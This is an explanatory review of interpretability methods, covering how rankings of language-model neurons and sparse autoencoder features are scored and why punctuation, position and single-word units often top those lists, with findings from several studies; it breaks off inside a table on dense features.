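# Why formatting and structural features rank high in lists of neurons and sparse autoencoder features

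## What is a discovery list, and how is one made?

A discovery list is a ranking of a language model's internal units. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, score every unit, sort the units by score and read the top of the list to learn what the model represents. They are usually looking for ideas, such as a place, an emotion or an intention to deceive, but they often find line breaks, commas, positions in a list and single words. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) searched Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet for particular concepts and found that the most active units on a prompt often tracked syntax, punctuation or specific words unrelated to the concept. It is hard to judge how much of this comes from the model and how much from the scoring without knowing what the units are and what the scores measure.

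### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model works on tokens, which can be words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. It converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. Each token therefore has a running total, called the residual stream, that continues from the first layer to the last. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token on its own. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

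The neurons sit inside the MLP. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the activation of neuron $j$ on a token as

$$a_j = \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

Here $x$ is the rescaled residual stream vector at that token, $w_j$ and $b_j$ are weights learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps negative inputs to roughly zero. A neuron therefore detects one direction, and its activation is larger the further $x$ points along $w_j$. GPT2-medium, a small model by present standards, has 98,304 neurons. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), uses the word more broadly, counting any single dimension of any component's output as a neuron, and older ranking studies do the same.

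Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. No single label fits such a neuron, so they and others turned to sparse autoencoders. The suspected cause is superposition, meaning that a model may represent more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own direction spread across many neurons.

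### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network. Researchers train it on the activations of the first, and its job is to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions out of a very large stock. For a vector $x$ and a stock of $M$ directions, where $M$ is far larger than the length of $x$, the encoder computes

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

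for each feature $i$, and the decoder adds the directions up again:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The vectors $e_i$ and $d_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ and $c$ are all learned. An SAE feature is one direction $d_i$, and $f_i(x)$ is its activation. If every $d_i$ has length one, training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises activity, with weight $\lambda$, and pushes most features to exactly zero on any given token. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, fewer than 300 features were active on the average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activations. Any ranking of these features therefore omits whatever accounts for the remaining variance, which is up to 35 percent.

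*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which calls the learned directions latents, describes two common later designs. A TopK SAE keeps only the $K$ largest activations on each token. A JumpReLU SAE zeroes every activation below a learned threshold, and its training penalises the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations. Discovery lists work the same way for all of these designs.

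### Why anyone needs a list

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Roughly 65 percent of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning that they were never active over a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million live features. Spending one minute on each of these would take a person about 23 years of continuous work.

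The number of features grows further when every layer has its own SAE. McDougall and colleagues released SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, Google's open-weight family, with widths from about 16,000 features to a million. Even a modest set-up yields an unmanageable number of features. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses one SAE of 16,384 features for each of the 26 layers of the small model Gemma-2-2B, for a total of 425,984.

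Automatic labelling makes each entry quicker to read. In the procedure that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position*, a second language model receives texts that strongly activate a feature and texts that do not, and names what the first group has in common. Someone still has to choose which labels to look at, and does so by sorting.

Labelling also uses a ranking, but of texts for one unit, whereas a discovery list ranks units for a set of texts. Sajjad and colleagues call the first "concept search" and the second "neuron search".

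### The scoring rules

A unit has a separate activation on every token, so a score must reduce thousands or millions of numbers to one. We write $f_i(x,t)$ for the activation of unit $i$ on token $t$ of text $x$.

**Maximum activation** takes the largest value:

$$a_i(x) = \max_t f_i(x,t)$$

The score over many texts is the largest of these maxima, so a unit ranks high if it is very strongly active on even a single token.

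**Mean activation** averages over all $T$ tokens:

$$\bar{f}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{x,t} f_i(x,t)$$

Here a unit ranks high by being active often, strongly, or both. Summing instead of averaging changes the scores but not the ranking, because $T$ is the same for every unit.

The next rules need two sets of texts, $P$ with some concept and $N$ without it. **Difference in means** is the plain subtraction

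$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i^{P} - \bar{a}_i^{N}$$

where the bars are averages of $a_i(x)$ over each set. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, apply the same subtraction to whole activation vectors, which produces a direction for the concept. Applied to one unit at a time, it produces a score. A unit ranks high if it is more active where the concept is present, measured in its own raw scale, so a unit that runs to large values has a head start.

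**Cohen's d** removes that advantage by dividing the gap by the typical spread:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{P} - \bar{a}_i^{N}}{s_i}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{(n_P-1)(s_i^P)^2 + (n_N-1)(s_i^N)^2}{n_P+n_N-2}}$$

The $n$ are the numbers of texts in each set, and $s_i^P$ and $s_i^N$ are the standard deviations. A unit now ranks high only if its gap is large relative to how much its activation varies within each set. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, apply this rule to the maxima $a_i(x)$. They prefer the maximum to the mean because it depends less on a text's length and on how often the same cue recurs.

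**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores size altogether. Draw one text $p$ from $P$ and one text $q$ from $N$ at random. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_i = \Pr[a_i(p) > a_i(q)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[a_i(p) = a_i(q)]$$

A value of 1 means the unit separates the sets perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. The term for ties matters with SAE features because a feature can be zero on both texts. A unit's score depends only on whether it puts the texts in the right order.

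**Correlation with another model** dispenses with concepts. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, reasoned that separately trained models should learn similar properties, so the important neurons ought to turn up in more than one of them. For neuron $i$ in model $m$ they compute

$$\mathrm{MaxCorr}(i) = \max_{j,\; m' \neq m} |\rho(i,j)|$$

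where $j$ runs over the neurons of every other model $m'$ and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation of the two neurons' activations on the same words. Their stricter variant, MinCorr, finds the best match in each other model and keeps the worst of these, which means that a neuron needs a counterpart everywhere. Gurnee and colleagues average the best matches across models and subtract a baseline, the best correlation with random mixtures of neurons. In each version a unit ranks high if its pattern of activity comes back when someone trains the model again.

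None of the rules so far involves the model's output. **Ablation effect** does. Choose an output measure $m$, for example the logit of "sad" minus the logit of "happy" as the next word, then set the unit to zero and run the model again:

$$A_i = m(x) - m(x \mid f_i \leftarrow 0)$$

A unit ranks high if removing it changes the output. This method takes a lot of compute because every active feature at every token position needs a separate run of the model.

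**Attribution** estimates the same quantity from a gradient:

$$\hat{A}_i = f_i(x,t)\,\bigl(d_i \cdot \nabla m\bigr)$$

The gradient $\nabla m$ with respect to the activation vector at token $t$ gives the rate at which $m$ changes for a small step in any direction. Multiplying it by the feature's direction and activation estimates how much removing the feature would change $m$. The estimate is approximate because the model is not linear, but a single gradient computation covers all features at once. Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between attribution and ablation effects in their case studies, and often used attribution to pick which features to ablate. A unit gets a high attribution score only if it is active and the output is sensitive to its direction.

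### Corpus, prompt and contrast

The same rule gives quite different lists when applied to different text, and reports that "the top features are punctuation" are hard to compare unless they specify the kind of list.

A corpus list scores each unit over a large, mixed body of text. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, computed their correlations over 100 million tokens. A high rank reflects a unit's general behaviour rather than its behaviour on any one subject.

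A prompt list covers a single text, or even a single token. Templeton and colleagues found that the five most active features on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" were for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, words in phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and the names of landmarks. For longer texts, the researcher has to combine results across tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) sums each feature over all the tokens of one turn in a conversation and keeps the top 128. Even short inputs need such a cut-off. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, between about 10,700 and 31,100 features receive a nonzero attribution score on each example, even after excluding every feature that activates equally on the original input and an altered copy. Sajjad and colleagues warn that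 an interpretation drawn from one example may not reflect a neuron's role over a large corpus.

A contrast list ranks units by how differently they respond to two sets of texts. Ma and colleagues compare reasoning with non-reasoning text and take the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d. Templeton and colleagues used a rougher version without a score. They kept features that were active on every prompt in a positive set and, often, inactive on a negative set. Researchers can split texts by a concept they already have in mind, such as whether the text contains a lie. They can also start without knowing which concept they are looking for, for example by splitting headlines by how many clicks they drew and seeing which features differ. Peng and colleagues regard finding concepts nobody had specified as the real strength of SAEs.

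A unit that is active on commas will rank high by mean activation over a corpus, and on almost any prompt. It should drop out of a list made by contrasting two sets of text, unless one set contains more commas. Units for the start-of-sequence token, where transformers produce abnormally large activations, behave in much the same way. Templeton and colleagues had to set several of them aside before a list ranked by average activation on one prompt became readable.

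### Structural, token-identity and semantic features

The top entries in a list fall roughly into three classes. A feature is structural if position, delimiters, formatting or grammatical role explains its activity. Claude 3 Sonnet has features for particular positions in a list, and Templeton and colleagues found that they activated whether the items were numbers, letters, first names or nonsense pairs of capitals. The features were inactive on the first line of the test, probably because nothing yet marked the text as a series of lists.

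A token-identity feature is active on a particular token, whatever the context. One feature in the same model, for example, is active on the word "alone". A semantic feature responds to meaning. A neighbouring example is active on text about needing or wanting to be alone, including "she would probably want some time to herself", which doesn't contain the word.

"Explains" can have an exact meaning here. Gurnee and colleagues label every token with $y=1$ if it has some property, such as containing a digit, and $y=0$ if it does not. They then compute how much of the variance in a neuron's activations $v$ disappears once the label is known:

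$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

with $\beta$ the share of tokens that have the property. A result near 1 means that the property accounts for almost everything the neuron does. They ran several hundred such tests, using labels from the vocabulary and from a program that tags grammar. Topics and ideas have no comparable labels. For those they fell back on the source of each text and on topics labelled by hand, and they acknowledge that this leaves many interpretable neurons uncategorised. Any count of the classes that relies on automatic tests will therefore tend to miss semantic units more often than structural ones.

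The categories also overlap. A unit for comments in computer code tracks both a format and a topic. The feature for "bridge" in several languages seems to belong with word features, but the word is a different token in Russian, so the feature must track something closer to a meaning. *ScopeSAE* (2026) has a feature for "Mr", "Ms" and "Dr" that is also active on the full stop after a title, which makes it partly token-identity and partly structural. The paper puts it under "token-level / syntactic / noise", a category that doesn't separate the two.

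Other papers define the categories differently. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) separates features that peak on a single content word, such as "Texas", from features that peak on a family of related words, but calls both semantic. The "Texas" detector is a token-identity feature by the definitions above. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) uses a language model to judge separately whether each feature's description involves code or mathematics and whether it involves syntax or text structure, so a feature can belong to both categories.

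## What do rankings of neurons put at the top?

Some of the earliest rankings come from machine translation. In 2018, two overlapping teams at MIT and the Qatar Computing Research Institute ranked the neurons of translation systems built from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word and updates a running state. They wanted to find the neurons that mattered to translation without first deciding what those neurons should represent. Many of the neurons near the top represented word position, word identity or punctuation.

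### Four rankings of one translator

Bau and colleagues trained 18 models on United Nations documents, three to translate into each of five languages and three to copy English. They ranked the 500 neurons in the top layer of each model's encoder, the half that processes the source sentence. Two of their four ranking rules, MaxCorr and MinCorr, match single neurons with single neurons, while the other two use whole layers. LinReg uses linear regression to predict a neuron's activation from all the neurons of another model, and ranks the neuron high if the error is small. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds the directions in two models' activations that correlate most closely, so its list contains mixtures of neurons.

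They took the top ten neurons from each list in an English–Spanish model and computed how much of each neuron's variance is explained by the word's position in the sentence, and how much by the word's identity. In the table below, a neuron counts under a heading if that property explains more than half of its variance.

| Rule | Position | Word identity | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxCorr | 3 | 3 | 4 |
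| MinCorr | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| LinReg | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| SVCCA | 1 | 9 | 0 |

Position explains at least 63 percent of the variance in eight of the ten neurons that MinCorr ranks highest. In LinReg's top ten, word identity explains at least 83 percent of the variance in seven. The model and text are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the score used to rank the neurons. Bau and colleagues suggest that a word carries several kinds of linguistic information, which the encoder spreads over many neurons and a regression can recombine, whereas position is a simple quantity that a few neurons can represent.

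At least one of the four MaxCorr neurons in the last column probably tracks grammar rather than meaning, so a neuron that tracks neither position nor word identity can still be structural. In one English–Spanish model, neuron 221 is the best at separating the first word of a noun phrase from the words inside and outside it, with 79 percent accuracy. One of the four neurons has the same number and the same place in the MaxCorr list.

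In each of the 15 models that really translated, the team also looked for the neuron that best predicted whether a word was inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets. MaxCorr ranked this neuron in the top 40 of 500 in 13 of the models, and in about the top ten in seven. In the other two models, even the best neuron was a poor detector and hardly better than the second best, which suggests that no single neuron tracked parentheses there. The choice of ranking rule mattered here too, since MinCorr never ranked the parentheses neuron higher than about 34th.

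Other neurons high in the MaxCorr lists were active on month names, on four-digit numbers, and on numbers only when they open a sentence, as in the numbered paragraphs of a UN resolution. Such neurons probably rank higher because the corpus has so many numbered paragraphs and bracketed names, but nobody repeated the ranking on other text, such as novels. The team called the position and word neurons important but less interesting as evidence about language, and went on to study grammar neurons. By changing one tense neuron, they could switch a verb from past to present in 67 percent of cases. Changing five neurons for each property worked in only 37 percent of cases for grammatical number and 21 percent for gender, and they conjectured that the model spreads these two properties across more neurons.

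To check whether the top-ranked neurons mattered for translation, Bau and colleagues set neurons to zero and measured the drop in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. Removing the top 50 of the 500 neurons lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points under MaxCorr, MinCorr and LinReg, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 or 3. Under SVCCA, removing just the top five directions lowered it by 15. The top of each list therefore contains something translation depends on. But a block of 50 includes position, word and grammar neurons, so the test can't show which kind caused the drop.

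### A few neurons for a full stop, dozens for nouns

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues used a method closely related to MaxCorr to rank neurons in LSTM language models and in models that translate from English to French, French to English and German to English. Several of the top neurons again tracked position in the sentence. Some of the others corresponded to what the team called fundamental structural properties, namely relations, conjunctions, determiners and punctuation. Earlier research had shown that word position matters in translation, so the team took the high rank of position neurons as a sign that the ranking worked.

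They also tried ranking the neurons of a single network by variance or by distance from the mean. The top 50 neurons in each of these lists included at most four (less than 10 percent) of the top 50 in the cross-model list. Removing neurons in the order of the single-model lists also did less damage than removing them in the cross-model order. The team did not describe what the other neurons in the single-model lists were active on. The position and punctuation result therefore applies only to the cross-model rankings, and these experiments don't show whether ranking by variance alone would favor the same kinds of neurons.

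The paper's other method explains more about why grammar words do so well. It trains a linear classifier to predict a label, such as "noun" or "end of sentence", from all the neurons at once, by minimising

$$-\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1 \|\theta\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|\theta\|_2^2$$

where $l_i$ is the label of word $x_i$ and $\theta$ holds one weight per neuron and label. The first penalty pushes most weights to zero. The second lets neurons that vary together share the weight, so that the classifier does not pick one of them arbitrarily. The neurons with the largest weights count as the salient ones for a label, up to the point where they hold a quarter of its total weight.

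By this count, sentence ends, question adverbs such as "where" and "when", and German postpositions each needed fewer than ten neurons. The names of the months needed only a couple. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen each, and locations were similarly spread out. Dalvi and colleagues describe this as a split between closed classes, which have a small fixed membership, and open classes, to which a language keeps adding words. A full stop can thus have one strong neuron while a noun has dozens of weak ones, which gives the full stop an advantage in any list that scores neurons one at a time.

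The language models seemed to concentrate information more than the translators did. A classifier retrained on only the top tenth of neurons beat one retrained on the bottom tenth by an average of 12.8 percentage points in the translators and 25.5 points in the language models. The task may not be the cause of this difference, because the translators also read sentences in both directions, while the language models read in only one.

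Ablation gave results much like those of the first study. Removing the top 50 neurons in the cross-model list, 2.5 percent of the total, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. The team also tried removing neurons in order of their weight for either parts of speech or semantic tags, which label word meanings. Both orders did less harm than the cross-model order, but the semantic order did slightly more than the part-of-speech order. This is weak evidence against the idea that a translation model depends more on neurons for grammar than on neurons for meaning.

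### Transformers: word detectors and position ranges

Transformers have far more neurons than these LSTMs, but the same kinds appear in both. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The study classified neurons but did not rank them. OPT uses ReLU, so each neuron is either exactly zero or active on a given token, and the classification uses only that distinction.

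In the early layers they found many token detectors. A neuron qualified if it was active at least 95 percent of the time when one of a handful of tokens appeared, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of all its activity. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 of them, well under 1 percent of its neurons. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". Different layers cover largely different words. No layer covers more than about 1,500 tokens, but together they cover over 10,000. Other neurons detect particular sequences of two or three tokens. More than 80 percent of the token detectors also make the model less likely to predict the token that activated them. The researchers interpret this as clearing out the current word to make room for the next one.

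For position they measured how much a neuron's activity reveals about where in the text a token stands. If $p(k)$ is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position $k$, and $p$ is its average over all $T$ positions, the mutual information is

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\left[p(k)\log\frac{p(k)}{p} + (1-p(k))\log\frac{1-p(k)}{1-p}\right]$$

This value is zero for a neuron that is active equally often at every position. Voita and colleagues called a neuron positional if the value exceeded 0.05. Some of these neurons are on in certain bands of positions and off in the others, whether the text comes from Wikipedia, mathematics exercises or code. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons have evenly offset bands that together cover all 2,048 positions. Position here means the place in the whole input, not the place in the sentence, as it did for the translation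 models.

Larger models have more token detectors and more dead neurons. In some layers of the largest, more than 70 percent of neurons were never active on over 20 million tokens. The largest models also lack the banded position neurons and keep only coarser patterns, such as activity that stops after a certain position. These differences are almost entirely in the first half of the network, so ranking neurons in an early layer draws on a very different population from ranking those in a late one. The 350-million-parameter model is an exception, apparently because it applies normalisation after each block instead of before it. It has no dead neurons and its activity isn't concentrated on a few tokens, so the number of token detectors can depend on a minor design choice as well as on size.

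### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee and colleagues applied the cross-model idea to transformers. They compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start training, and called a neuron universal if its average best match in the other copies exceeded the random baseline by more than 0.5. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.27 percent) were universal. The share was 4.16 percent in GPT2-small and 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M, another small model.

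The team inspected many of these neurons by hand and sorted them into families. The layers in the table count from zero.

| Family | Active on | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | one word or part of a word | first two layers |
| Position | the token's place in the input | layers 0 to 2 |
| Previous token | whatever follows a certain token, such as a comma | layers 4 to 6 |
| Syntax | negation, plurals, verb forms | no particular layers |
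| Semantic | a topic, a region or a kind of text | not stated |

Unigram neurons were the most common type, though the paper gives no share for any family. They include neurons for single letters, which the team found for 18 of the 26 letters. These neurons are most active on the letter standing alone and less active on tokens that begin with it. The paper also reports many semantic neurons, including ones for places in Canada, in Japan and in Latin America, for medical text, and for non-English text.

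Two details of the method affect how many structural neurons could qualify. The correlations exclude line breaks and the start-of-sequence token, so a neuron active only on those had little chance of being counted as universal. The structural and word neurons in the table qualified without those tokens. The families also group neurons by what activates them, which suits early layers better than late ones. In the later layers, almost all universal neurons have a recognisable effect on the output, such as raising the probability of every year between 1700 and 2050 or lowering that of every token with an opening parenthesis.

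Gurnee and colleagues also ranked neurons by the size of their weights, which requires no text. Training penalised large weights, so they reasoned that a neuron with large weights must be useful enough to justify the penalty. Most of the top neurons were active on the start-of-sequence token, and the team judged them relatively uninteresting. The fifteenth was the exception. It barely changes which next token the model predicts, but it makes the prediction less certain. No property of the input defines this neuron, so it doesn't fit well into any of the three classes (structural, token-identity and semantic).

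### What this does to a count

Automatic tests tend to miss semantic neurons, so a count of the families in a ranked list will understate how many there are. Counting the unclassified neurons as semantic would not fix this, because an unclassified neuron is not necessarily semantic. The four MaxCorr neurons that neither position nor word identity explained are one example. Another is the previous-token family, which the automatic tests on GPT-2 missed at first. Gurnee and colleagues noticed a neuron that was active after commas, reran all their word tests with the labels shifted by one token, and found many more like it. Until then, these neurons would have counted as unexplained, although a very simple rule describes them.

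Duplicates distort the count in the other direction. GPT-2 often has several universal neurons for the same word, and it has 105 for the start of the sequence. These are seldom exact copies, since their weights differ, and they may respond differently to rarer inputs. But a reader of the list will see the same label repeatedly, and the number of neurons will exceed the number of things they represent. Counting distinct signals instead of neurons could change the apparent skew considerably.

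### Does the mix change in larger models?

The broadest recent study of neurons shared across models is *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, by Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026). They compared models with up to about 30 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. They ran pairs of similarly sized models on the same text, about 10 million tokens long, and looked for pairs of neurons, one from each model, that were each other's closest match by correlation, which they call Rosetta neurons.

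The number of Rosetta neurons grows roughly as $N^\alpha$, where $N$ is the total number of neurons and $\alpha$ is between 0.5 and 0.7. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by more than half. Untrained networks showed no such trend. The trend also disappeared in trained networks when the researchers shuffled the text positions of one model relative to the other, which rules out the matching procedure as the cause.

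They explain the pattern with a model of limited space. Features have an order of importance $r = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, and the importance of each falls off as $r^{-\beta}$ with $\beta > 1$. Let $s_r$ measure how far feature $r$ dominates the neuron that tracks it best. A network gains $r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r)$ from a cleaner neuron for feature $r$, but the sum of all the $s_r$ cannot exceed a fixed multiple of $N$. The best allocation is

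$$s_r = \max\left\{0,\ \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1\right\}, \qquad r_0 \propto N^{1/\beta}$$

Features beyond rank $r_0$ get no neuron of their own and remain in mixtures that differ between networks. Because $r_0$ grows more slowly than $N$, the number of neurons that two networks can share also grows more slowly than $N$. The measured exponents correspond to values of $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. Nobody has measured feature importance directly, so the fit supports the model but doesn't confirm its assumptions.

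If the model is right, a larger network should have clean neurons for rarer things. Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 passages that most activated each Rosetta neuron in the Pythia models and sorted them by document type. As the models grew, code and mathematics became increasingly overrepresented relative to their share of the text, while general prose and conversation declined. All the Pythia models had the same training data, so greater exposure to code is unlikely to explain this shift.

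These neurons seem less tied to commas and single words, but the kind of document a neuron responds to doesn't show whether it tracks formatting or something more abstract. A neuron most active in code may track semicolons or indentation, and one most active in mathematics may track the markup around formulas. The paper's best example is ambiguous in the same way. One neuron in Pythia-6.9B could pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in several programming languages with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.98 out of 1. That is remarkably selective for one neuron, but JavaScript has a distinctive syntax, so the neuron could reach this score without tracking anything more abstract.

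### Syntax neurons in one layer of GPT-2

The closest look at neurons that are active nearly all the time is in *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), which examined all 3,072 neurons in the last layer of GPT2-small on 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Seven of them were active on between 79 and 91 percent of tokens. One is active on "and", "but" and "also" in the middle of a clause and inactive at clause boundaries. The one with the highest average activation among the seven favours ordinal numbers, lists and parallel phrases, and it should appear near the top of any ranking of that layer by mean activation. Only one of the seven has a plainly non-syntactic role, favouring currencies, dates and names over abstract adjectives.

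Balogh chose these neurons partly because they were active on more than 75 percent of tokens, so the search guaranteed that they would be active often. The labels also deserve some caution because they are based on which words raise or lower a neuron's activity, and a neuron active on nine tokens in ten may be better described by the few places where it is inactive. The label "argument structure", for instance, is based on activity around "leadership", "validity" and "one of the".

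Not all structural neurons in the same layer are active often. Five neurons detect boundaries between paragraphs and clauses, and the clearest paragraph detector is active on only 4 percent of tokens. A ranking by activation frequency would put the list neuron near the top and the paragraph neuron far below it. A ranking by maximum activation could well reverse their order.

Ranking neurons by the size of their output gives yet another order. Balogh examines the roughly 11 percent of tokens on which one neuron is unusually active. On those tokens, five neurons supply 54 percent of the combined output of 20 specialised neurons and the rest of the layer, measured by vector length. They push the prediction towards "the", "in", "and", "a" and the comma. Yet deleting all five raises the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.2 percent, while deleting ten others that supply 23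 percent of the output raises it by 1.3 percent. Attribution methods also repeatedly select some of these neurons for unrelated factual prompts. These findings concern one layer of one small model on encyclopedia text, and the same organisation did not appear in any earlier layer.

None of these studies ranks the neurons of a current model and counts how many of the top ones are structural. Voita and colleagues define their neurons exactly but don't rank them, Gurnee and colleagues group neurons into families but don't report each family's share, and Dravid and colleagues sort documents instead of signals. The closest thing to such a count is still the 2018 table, which has forty entries from a single English–Spanish translation model.

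## What do rankings of sparse autoencoder features put at the top?

Researchers turned to SAEs partly because single neurons are hard to label. Templeton and colleagues found SAE features for sarcasm, secrecy and errors in computer code. They also remarked that when they sort features by activation on a prompt, features for syntax, punctuation and specific words often come first. They made this remark from experience, in a passage on how to search a large dictionary of features, and didn't measure how often it happens.

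### One word or a whole prompt

The same paper's list for the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" doesn't have this problem, since none of its five features tracks punctuation or position. Two are clearly semantic, one for the bridge itself and one for landmarks. The bridge feature is also active on photographs of the bridge and on descriptions of it in Japanese, Russian and Greek. The other three features are tied more closely to particular words.

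Templeton and colleagues ranked features by their average activation over a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone and the model must complete "John feels". After they set aside the start-of-sequence features, a semantic feature for wanting to be alone came first, but the next two were active on "be" in "want to be" and on the word "alone".

The two lists cover different amounts of text. "Bridge" is a content word and the last token of a name, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* cites earlier research in which models concentrated information about a named thing on the name's last token. A list for that token leaves out features that are active only on the start-of-sequence token, the article or the full stop. The researcher therefore does much of the filtering by choosing that token. Choosing a token is easy for a bridge, but harder for a lie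 that is spread over a paragraph.

A list of the most active features on a well-chosen token will still miss the concept if the SAE has no feature for it. Templeton and colleagues gave the model phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five most active features on the final token, and had a person judge whether any of the features' labels specifically indicated the concept. Even their largest SAE had features for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. Rare concepts were missing most often. An SAE became more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency in the training text reached roughly one divided by the number of live features. For concepts below that frequency, the top features are usually for something broader or more superficial.

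### Combining the tokens of a longer text

In a longer text, how a feature's activations are combined across tokens affects which features rank highest. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* compared taking the maximum with taking the sum over the tokens of a turn, in conversations with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It also trained a different SAE on the residual stream averaged over the whole turn, so that each feature has only one activation per turn.

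A language model then received the labels of the top 128 features and had to pick the matching text from ten candidates. It succeeded 95.0 percent of the time with the list based on maxima, 87.0 percent with the one based on sums, and 73.9 percent with the one from the turn-averaged SAE. Ranking by maxima puts rare features tied to particular words near the top, and these make a text easier to identify. But when the judge had to say which list described the turn's content, form and tone more fully, the turn-averaged list won 87.9 percent of its comparisons. Researchers who read the top of a list usually want this kind of description.

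One example is a turn with the incorrect claim that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged list includes a feature for incorrect answers to such puzzles. The ordinary SAE's list, ranked by sums, has features for digits and numerical reasoning but none for the mistake. For a blog outline on car safety, the ordinary list has features for bullets, section markers and forms of the word "design", but none for cars or regulation. The researchers picked these examples by hand because the contrast was clear, so the examples don't show how common the difference is.

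It is less clear whether sums are better than maxima for an ordinary SAE. On inspection, the researchers found that sums captured a turn's general character far more reliably. But the lists based on maxima won 67.0 percent of their pairwise comparisons, compared with 60.2 percent for sums. Sums did slightly better in a test that ranked all the lists at once.

### Features that are active much of the time

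Some lists don't depend on a particular prompt, such as a ranking of an SAE's features by how often they are active over a large body of text. Dense features come first in this ranking. SAE training pushes features to be active rarely, so many people suspected that dense features were a by-product of training, and some added penalties to get rid of them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, counting a feature as dense if it was active on more than 10 percent of tokens.

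Researchers trained an SAE on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and found the subspace spanned by its dense features, which is the set of all directions that combining them can produce. They deleted that subspace from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. Almost no dense features appeared. When they instead deleted the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features, the retrained SAE still had plenty of dense ones. The results were the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 features, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense features. At least in this layer, dense features come from something in the residual stream.

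Dense features also tend to come in opposite pairs. An SAE activation can't be negative, so to represent a quantity that goes both up and down, the SAE needs one feature for each direction. Using the encoder vectors $e_i$ and decoder vectors $d_i$, Sun and colleagues score how well a feature is paired by

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \mathrm{sim}(e_i, e_j)\cdot \mathrm{sim}(d_i, d_j)$$

where sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. Two opposite features score close to 1, because the product of two values near −1 is positive. Near-identical features would score high too, but the researchers found none. Most features that are active on over 30 percent of tokens score above 0.9. A frequency list can therefore contain the same signal twice under two labels, much as GPT-2 has several neurons for one word.

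### Six kinds of dense feature

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense features of ready-made SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using an automatic test for each class.

| Class | What it tracks | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the input | rank correlation with that distance above 0.4, positive or negative |
| Part of speech | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | AUROC above 0.75 for predicting when the feature is active |
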